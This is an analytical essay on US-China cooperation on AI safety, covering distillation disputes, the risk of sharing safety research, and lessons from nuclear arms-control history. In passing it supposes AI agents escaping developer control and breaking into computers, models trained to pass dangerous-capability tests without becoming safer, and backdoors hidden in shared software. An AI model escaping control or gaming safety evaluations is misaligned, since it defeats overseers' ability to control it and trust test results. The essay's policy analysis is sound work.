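Chinese commentators often call the distillation complaint "the thief crying thief". Guanxin, another Guancha column, argues that Anthropic trained its models on material scraped from the internet without permission and then accused Chinese companies of much the same thing. The news site 36Kr suggested that Anthropic timed the accusation to help it in its dispute with the Pentagon. The only evidence for this is that the dates fit, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to complain at any time.

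The comparison with training data is reasonable. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books was roughly $3,000 per book for about half a million books. Both kinds of copying take something valuable without the owner's consent. But the authors could sue Anthropic in a court that could make it pay, while Anthropic would have much more trouble collecting from a company in Beijing that used false accounts. Someone who thinks both are wrong can fairly ask for a remedy in each case.

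Guanxin also saw a form of surveillance in Anthropic's claim that it could trace suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese companies. ChinaTalk replies that developers of open models can watch their customers just as closely when they sell access through their own servers, although customers who run an open model on their own machines avoid this monitoring.

The complaint about copying has little to do with China's political system. A company could make the same complaint about a French firm that copied its work, so even a proven double standard on copying would not weaken the case against helping an authoritarian state.

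### Where the argument fails

The first premise is partly wrong about Anthropic, its main target. Anthropic's objections to the Chinese regime have led it to oppose selling China advanced chips, but it still supports safety talks.

The step from the second premise to the third is also weak. However much money Anthropic takes from Abu Dhabi, the police in Xinjiang still did what investigators found. Anthropic could resolve the inconsistency either by helping China or by returning the Emirati money, and someone who dislikes authoritarian governments would presumably prefer that it return the money.

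A developer can refuse to strengthen one authoritarian state without having to refuse every transaction with every other, but it does need to explain what makes the transactions different. Wiblin makes a similar argument about government control of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen had mocked people for wanting such control and then objecting when the Pentagon tried to exert some. Wiblin answers that a person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

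Hypocrisy is most relevant when a speaker asks for trust. Outsiders can check a claim about facial recognition in Xinjiang for themselves, but they would have to trust a promise that American developers would use a large lead responsibly. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake makes Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. If he is right, people should give less weight to the company's promises. Despite his doubts about Anthropic's motives, Tokson generally agrees with its main policy of restricting chip exports to China.

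The Pentagon dispute weakens Anthropic's argument more than the Gulf money does, because it bears directly on the claim that powerful AI is safer in democratic hands. An elected government demanded the freedom to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and punished the company that refused. Whether or not Amodei is sincere, that is evidence about how Washington might behave with a large lead. It should lower confidence that an American lead would be harmless, though it doesn't make the American and Chinese governments equivalent.

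### Unequal standards in American policy

A double standard in policy is a separate problem from a hypocritical executive. If Amodei resigned, the United States would still welcome Emirati investment in AI while restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Whether that is defensible depends on the policy's purpose. If the purpose is to punish repression, the United States ought to treat both countries severely, but if it is to stop a military rival from catching up, there are good grounds to treat them differently, because the Emirates is not about to overtake the United States.

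American officials and companies often use the language of the first policy to defend the second, which makes diplomacy harder. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese audiences took the Pentagon dispute as evidence that American talk of democratic AI is more about competitive advantage than principle. A Chinese negotiator who believes this will expect moral objections to disappear when Washington wants something and to return afterwards. This is probably the best point in favour of the inconsistency argument, because it holds even if Anthropic's criticism is true, as long as Beijing no longer believes it is sincere.

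Defenders of American policy can rightly answer that no government applies its principles evenly, and that if only governments with faultless records could object to China's conduct in Xinjiang, nobody would. American officials could fairly easily remedy the diplomatic problem by saying openly that the chip rules are about military power and raising human rights as a separate subject.

### What this means for cooperation

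A government's character matters most when cooperation would increase its power. A state that tracks a minority through facial recognition and phone monitoring should not be given better surveillance tools, and its critics have good reason not to want it to lead in AI. They might also refuse to share a method that could help it monitor people, even if the method could also be used for safety.

Exchanging warnings is different because a call from Beijing about a runaway AI agent would give the Chinese police no new power over anyone in Xinjiang. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on nuclear dangers while condemning its political system. A political system's character still somewhat affects how reliable the warnings are, because officials who fear punishment for bad news may pass it on late. The same worry applies less strongly to any government that dislikes embarrassment,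 including the American one.

A consistent critic of Beijing can therefore favour talks. They might refuse both Emirati money and Chinese customers, campaign for Uyghur prisoners, and still want a working channel for communicating about AI incidents. Ding, for example, worries about AI surveillance and also worries that chip controls harm cooperation.

Someone can also accept the whole charge of hypocrisy and still oppose cooperation. They may think Anthropic is cynical and the US government abusive, but expect China to break any agreement it signs. A civil libertarian might distrust both governments and see a joint limit on AI as two surveillance states agreeing to keep a powerful technology for themselves. Proof that the Americans are hypocrites would strengthen that objection.

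## Whether sharing safety research would strengthen a rival

Someone with no political objection to working with China might still worry that safety research can also make AI more capable. If American scientists explain how to make a model more reliable, Chinese companies could use the explanation to build a better product or weapon. The danger depends greatly on what the scientists share.

### How safety work raises capability

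Some methods make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that get higher ratings. Developers use RLHF to discourage harmful advice, but it also makes models better at doing what users ask. RAND points out that RLHF works for whatever values the raters hold, so a developer could use it to teach Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

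Other safety work would need some adapting before it helped a rival. A developer can turn a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks into material for training it to help with them. Safety research also produces ideas that are useful elsewhere. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inner workings of models, mainly to find out whether the models are safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

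Making a model more controllable can also make it more dangerous if it is misused. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for precisely controlling a model's behaviour may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, even as they lower the risk of an AI takeover. *Position* (2026) warns that the same kind of technique could help censors. This is a realistic concern in China, where regulators already require chatbots to avoid banned political content. Neither paper concludes that researchers should stop trying to make AI behave as intended.

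Many safety methods make a model slightly worse or require extra work, a drawback researchers call a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its behaviour, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Sharing a method like this would do little to strengthen a rival, though the rival would also have less reason to adopt it.

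The concern is therefore about sharing methods that a company would want even if it cared nothing for safety. Chinese developers already know the most famous of these, RLHF, from published papers. RAND accepts that they will probably discover most of the others too, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. The gap is three to seven months, so a technique that saved a Chinese company two months would close a substantial part of it.

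### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of research in April 2025 to see which ones rivals could most safely share. They distinguish four risks:

- Joint work might advance AI everywhere, including abilities that one country would rather have alone or that nobody should have.
- It might help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers need to know those networks well.
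- A partner might abuse its access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The table gives their rating of each risk.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
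| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They get the best ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. The remaining danger is that governments and companies try to shape international standards to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecoms standards that Chinese organisations promoted and China could then impose on foreign companies, but they consider such abuse the exception.

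Verification research studies how to check claims, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Checking a claim rarely improves the model, and the partners can agree beforehand on what they will check. But they may have to reveal details of their chips, and a dishonest partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

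Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments can train any kind of model, which is why this area has the worst ratings. But sharing a cluster gives each partner a better chance of noticing if the other uses it for something else.

Evaluations are riskier to share than they sound, because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how dangerous it could be. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber abilities also contain specialist knowledge, and their numerical scores let anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

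None of the ratings is higher than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid cooperating on evaluations or infrastructure. The ratings are also judgements only about risk. Protocols may seem safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, in which case sharing them may not improve safety much. The four areas also leave out training methods like RLHF and most interpretability research, where safety and capability overlap most.

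### Later judgements

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more enthusiastic about evaluations. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), he calls shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things talks could produce. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, so this is a rough guide that can't settle hard cases. His view is compatible with that of Bucknall and colleagues, who deliberately left aside the benefits he is weighing. He also expects some safety breakthroughs to come from China, in which case the United States would gain from an exchange too.

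RAND was more cautious in January 2025, suggesting that the safer course might be to avoid technical subjects and discuss incident reporting, ways of managing risk, and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends almost the reverse order, with government experts regularly sharing research on assessing and reducing risks, and red lines left until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The recommendations differ because sharing research may reveal more technical secrets than agreeing on red lines, which gives away few, but it doesn't require a government to accept a limit.

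*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the most optimistic of these works. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the findings as benefiting everyone "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Bucknall, Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Fazl Barez also worked on the 2025 ratings, so this is not independent confirmation of them. No one involved in these later works measured how much a shared safety method had helped a competitor, so the disagreement is still one of judgement.

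### Better brakes and faster driving

Even a safety method that adds nothing to a model's abilities could strengthen a rival, because the rival might become willing to use the model more. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which might let Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. An army that doesn't trust its AI will keep it away from important decisions. If American research made the AI somewhat more reliable, the army might start using it where a remaining fault could set off a crisis.

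Increased use of AI systems could cancel the benefit of making them safer. If a shared technique reduces the chance of an accident per use by 25%, total accidents fall only if use grows by less than a third. An army that doubled its use would have 50% more accidents than before.

RAND's precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. Citing Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. By the same reasoning, a plain rule for reporting AI incidents should be easier to share than a training method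 that makes sense only to someone who knows how the model was built.

Washington decided differently about Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the overall risk.

China asked for the locks too, in a request that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, brought back to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site in 1982. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that by 1994 he and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead. If so, the refusal delayed China's access to the locks and lost the United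 States any goodwill or insight it might have gained by providing them.

The worry about Pakistan is plausible for military AI, where commanders may be holding back because they don't trust the technology. It is much weaker for chatbots and coding agents, since Chinese companies already release these widely with poor safeguards and the government wants most of the country to use AI agents by 2027. Teaching those companies to block requests for help with a pathogen would not speed up their releases.

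### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

American scientists eventually shared nuclear safety knowledge with China. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start the programme and still defends it, so his account is well informed but not impartial.

In 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Hecker had hoped to include basic science and, in time, the safety of the weapons themselves, but officials in Washington were worried about espionage and limited the programme to subjects such as guarding nuclear material and checking compliance with treaties. Its most important event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, at which the two sides showed Chinese officials how to protect and track nuclear material.

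The exchanges collapsed the following year. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in early 1999 that China had stolen weapon designs, and the press blamed Los Alamos. China then cut off contact with the American laboratories.

A review panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these secrets had probably sped up its weapons work, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in scientific contacts and wanted a separate assessment of them. The joint projects began only in 1997, so they can't have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, since Chinese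 weapons scientists had toured Los Alamos in the 1980s, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying there.

The visitors did learn how American laboratories worked, which no list of forbidden subjects could have prevented. Hecker believes that China wanted this knowledge more than it wanted particular secrets, and that it later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along American lines. Chinese AI researchers could likewise learn from a visit how an American company organises its safety team, even if nobody discussed its models.

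In return, the Americans saw more of China's weapons establishment than ever before, but not all of it. While Hecker was visiting China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory carried out a nuclear test that he didn't know about.

In the mid-2000s a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would call it legal but not beneficial, so the weapons scientists never resumed their programme. China's weapons laboratory continued to work with Russian institutes. American cooperation with Chinese civilian agencies was more successful. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics it improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and it also led to a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official work on nuclear security has since stalled, but experts from both countries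 held an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit working to reduce nuclear dangers.

An AI exchange could end in the same way, especially while Washington is accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models. If a theft came to light, Congress might blame the exchange whether or not it was responsible. Both sides would be wise to keep a detailed record of what they disclosed at each meeting, so that investigators could later check whether the stolen information had been shared there.

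### Sharing a test for biological misuse

Suppose CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has a test of whether a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and the Shanghai AI Lab would like to use it. CAISI could share only part of it. The method, questions, results and fixes would each reveal something different.

The method might be an uplift study, which Knight and Singer thought the two countries could safely discuss. One group of beginners gets the model, another gets only ordinary reference materials, and both attempt the same harmless tasks. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is ten percentage points. The design is much like that of a clinical trial, so explaining it reveals little as long as CAISI keeps its best prompts secret.

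The questions are far more sensitive. Specialists write them about the steps where beginners usually fail, so a full set with answers would be a guide to the hardest parts of the work. A developer could also train a model on them to improve its abilities or to teach it to pass the test without becoming safer. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure test environments that keep the questions private. CAISI can also download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without showing anyone the questions, but by then it is too late to delay the release.

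How much the results reveal depends on how detailed they are. A simple "fail" would be enough for a Chinese developer to know it should delay a release. A criminal could also learn from a breakdown of which steps the model handled well which model to use and what to ask it. If the model were an unreleased American one, the breakdown would show Beijing how far ahead the model was. The two governments could agree on a pass mark and exchange only passes and fails.

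*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of a model's training data. The filters leave a model with less information about dangerous biology, so sharing them wouldn't make a rival's AI more powerful. But software that recognises dangerous papers well could also help someone collect them, so CAISI might prefer to describe the filter in general terms. The Consensus also calls for worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Governments could cooperate on that without discussing anyone's models, and it would help stop an attacker whichever model they had used.

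CAISI could therefore give the Shanghai AI Lab the study design, a pass mark and an outline of the filter, but keep its questions and prompts private. The lab would have to write its own questions, and it probably could, since it has tested models for biological risks before.

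## What nuclear diplomacy and earlier US-China agreements show

The exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories were about sharing knowledge. Nuclear rivals have also agreed to contact each other in a crisis, to stop harassing each other's ships, and to limit or destroy weapons. Washington and Moscow made all of these kinds of agreements while preparing for war with each other, so hostility alone doesn't rule out an agreement on AI. Other attempts at agreement failed, for reasons that are relevant to planning talks with Beijing.

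### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under certain conditions. The offer began as a report by experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspections alone could stop a country from building bombs, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility. It would spread the facilities across several countries so that no country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed.

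President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it harder for Moscow to accept. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that he removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

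The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

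A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and that monitoring close enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. People in Washington joked about the Russians' lack of technical ability, and many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

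The episode is a problem for people who want the United States to secure a lead in AI before bargaining, because even a nuclear monopoly, the largest lead possible, didn't produce an agreement. This is only one case, and Stalin was an unusually difficult partner. But Moscow suspected Baruch of trying to make American dominance permanent, much as Beijing suspects Amodei. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that a rival can't be expected to find such a proposal fair.

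### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Both governments had suggested better communications before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed a rapid link between heads of government in April 1962. The Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, but only as part of a larger disarmament programme. In October the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Washington then proposed the link as a separate measure, and the two sides signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June.

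The memorandum is short and practical. It provides for a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government would write in its own language, keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Washington had argued that the governments did not need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link.

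This makes it somewhat less worrying that the 2026 incident channel has no public definition of an incident. A president can decide personally whether something is serious enough for a message, although a duty officer would need clearer instructions. The lack of any published arrangement for delivering AI warnings is more worrying, because the hotline's negotiators settled in detail how messages would be delivered.

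The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to stop Moscow from misreading US fleet movements in the Mediterranean. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two powers used it dozens of times in all. The governments also modernised it three times, which suggests that both found it worth having.

The hotline is probably the closest nuclear precedent for an AI incident channel, because neither side had to reveal anything about its weapons. However, American leaders in 1967 knew where their ships were going and why. A government whose developer has lost control of an AI agent may not know what the agent is doing. At first, it might be able to tell the other side little more than that something has gone wrong and nobody ordered it.

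### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other so closely in the 1960s that several collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. The two navies signed an agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, it banned simulating attacks and shining spotlights on another ship's bridge, and introduced standard signals. The Soviet navy had wanted fixed minimum distances between vessels, but the Americans refused. The agreement worked without fixed distances, although the two countries still disagreed about them 45 years later.

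Much of the success of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement came from a yearly meeting at which naval officers reviewed complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans recorded eight incidents involving the USS Harlan County, and some officials wanted to postpone the next review. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow on time, though it skipped the usual lavish outings.

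John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, spoke favourably of the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement in 1983. When the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a meeting, he said, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after hearing Soviet concerns. The two navies were still holding consultations in July 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

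The standing AI forum that Godek and Elmgren propose would similarly review incidents. Engineers could meet yearly to compare what went wrong and see whether earlier promises had changed anything. But an AI review would depend much more on what each side chose to report, because a Chinese developer normally can't see an American developer's near miss the way a captain can see another ship coming too close.

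### Limits on missiles

In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans had more, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had largely caught up in land-based missiles.

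Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first SALT agreements on 26 May 1972, the day after the naval one. Both countries promised to stop building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. They also limited submarine missile launchers to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. A companion treaty limited missile defences. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, and both promised not to hide anything from them, so neither had to admit inspectors. When the five-year limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep observing them while they negotiated a successor.

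SALT left out bombers and warheads, as Bowdoin College's *Tensions Thaw* notes. The United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew without breaking the limits on launchers. A ceiling on the compute used to train a model might fail in the same way, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded with a "dual-track" policy of deploying American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846, according to NATO (2019).

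Both countries also accepted inspectors on their territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists yearly limits of 20 short-notice inspections for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. These limits allowed up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, in addition to the initial inspections that established what each side had.

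The INF Treaty is the best historical support for negotiating from strength. NATO carried out its threat to deploy missiles, and the Soviet Union then gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, was also willing to let inspectors in, which helped. But the United States destroyed the missiles it had used as pressure, whereas Amodei would keep the chip controls even if China cooperated.

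The treaty lasted 31 years. In 2013 the United States told Russia it suspected that a new Russian cruise missile violated the range limit. Russia admitted in December 2017 that the missile existed but insisted that it was legal. The inspections had ended in 2001, and the treaty's commission for settling disputes didn't resolve this one. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

By then, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, was also complaining that the treaty did nothing about the growing threat from China, which had never joined, according to BloombergQuint's *Why U.S. May End Reagan Pact on Nukes Aimed at Europe*. A US-China agreement to limit AI could face the same objection if developers in a third country caught up.

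### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments also agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, but the convention had no inspections. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme, much of it within Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

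AI resembles biology more than missiles in that the same facility can do both peaceful and dangerous work. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a data centre that trains a medical model can also train one for cyberattacks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines violations of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, and recommends robust verification for any international agreement on AI. The Soviet case strongly supports that advice for agreements that limit what a country may build.

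It also suggests a danger for incident reporting. Soviet officials couldn't tell the truth about Sverdlovsk without admitting that they had broken the convention. If Washington and Beijing ever agree to limit AI, an accident might likewise reveal a forbidden project, and the developer's government would then have a strong reason to lie. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by promising not to use incident reports as evidence of violations, although a government that discovered a large secret programme this way would be very unlikely to ignore it.

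### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near China. Freeman and McFarland report that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Diplomats settled the dispute, and China released the crew after 11 days.

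The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use it in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace. China's defence minister refused the call, and the ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking. American officials had thought the link was for incidents like this.

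Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think crisis lines are like seatbelts for speeding drivers, because they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. Officials below the top leadership also can't speak to a foreign government until their superiors have agreed on a response, which may take days.

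The complaint about speeding drivers applies less to AI accidents, because a call about an escaped agent wouldn't make American patrols safer. The delay in deciding what to say would matter more, since an AI agent could break into many computers in 12 hours.

China did take a call in the autumn of 2020, when it feared that Trump might start a conflict before the American election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence link. Unofficial contacts had helped by telling the Pentagon that China was worried. Beijing may therefore answer when it fears an attack and wants information, as it might after a cyberattack of uncertain origin.

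Crisis Group views the overall record more favourably. It says the hotlines and regular defence talks contributed to stability, and notes that there had been no major incident between the two countries since 2001. The talks may well have helped, but the unanswered calls make it hard to give the hotlines much credit.

Doshi (2020) finds the US-China arrangements much weaker than the US-Soviet ones they were based on, and mainly blames Beijing. The rules for encounters at sea don't cover China's coast guard or its maritime militia, a force of fishing boats and other civilian vessels. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* raises a similar objection to a Soviet-style naval agreement with China, which would leave out these civilian proxies. An AI arrangement that didn't cover companies would have the same gap.

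Regular talks have often gone badly too. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel warns from experience as an American diplomat that past efforts turned into lists of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. The 2024 Geneva session on AI fits that description fairly well.

A written link might work better than a telephone. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text system that lets the recipient confirm that a message arrived without formally replying. A junior official in Beijing could confirm receipt without speaking for the government. Text also suits AI warnings, which may need to include network addresses or software details that are easy to mishear.

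### The 2015 agreement on hacking

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended its participation in a joint group on cybersecurity. In September 2015 the United States was threatening sanctions as Xi Jinping prepared for a state visit. He and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments, and each side had to rely on its own experts to detect violations.

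The American security company FireEye found far fewer successful intrusions by Chinese groups in 2016 than in earlier years. This is the best evidence that China complied, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption at the time, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect.

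By late 2018 American officials thought the agreement had failed. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that China was well outside the agreement's bounds. The next month prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked them to China's security ministry. China denied the accusations. Doshi writes more generally that limited US-China agreements on cyber matters have been abrogated.

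The agreement and the pressure that preceded it probably reduced commercial hacking for a while. The improvement ended as relations worsened, and by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war. The agreement is perhaps the most relevant precedent for a promise about how AI companies behave. Outsiders could see only part of the hacking, and investigators had to work out both who was responsible and whether a theft was meant to help a company. The distillation dispute of 2026 raises similar problems.

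### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

American and Soviet leaders negotiated over weapons their own governments controlled, but private companies build the leading AI models, and a president can't simply order those models scrapped. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that coordination is still manageable because there are only about two dozen frontier labs, most of them tied to the state. The small number is encouraging, but the claim about state ties fits Chinese developers better than American ones.

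As Goldstein and Salib argued, giving up AI would also hurt a country's economy in a way that giving up missiles doesn't. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little military value. AI has no obvious point at which a better system stops being useful, so each side may give up more by limiting AI than it did under SALT.

Limits on AI models are harder to enforce than limits on missiles because models can be copied. Inspectors who watched workers destroy an SS-20 missile knew it was gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors can keep a copy on another machine. AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years, and developers would replace their best models several times during talks of that length.

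Satellites could count missile silos, but they can see little of software. Chips and data centres are easier to observe. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests that checking AI might be about as hard as checking nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

Some specialists think the nuclear comparison does harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that require specific materials found in only some parts of the world. A general-purpose technology like AI is much harder to define in a treaty.

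In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests governing different kinds of AI differently. Nuclear-style control may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI is widely accessible, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. On this view, a nuclear programme is somewhat comparable to training a frontier model but not to running a downloaded copy.

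Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, defends the comparison on the grounds that it's useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and that the history gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry. These are fair reasons to study the cases, but they give little support for copying any of the treaties. The lessons about crisis communication probably transfer best, because a leader who doesn't know whether an attack was deliberate needs an explanation regardless of the technology involved.

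### Whether communication leads to limits

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. Less than seven weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The hotline may not have led to the treaty, since the Cuban crisis came before both and the three countries had been negotiating about tests since 1958.

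The test ban also came while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, so countries can sometimes agree to limits before their forces are balanced. The ban was relatively easy to accept because most forbidden tests could be detected from outside the testing country and both sides could keep testing underground. The Soviet Union still refused a missile freeze the next year. It accepted one in 1972, nine years after the hotline opened, when it had largely caught up. The naval agreement can't have led to SALT, since the two governments had been negotiating both for some time and signed them on consecutive days. Better relations probably helped with both.

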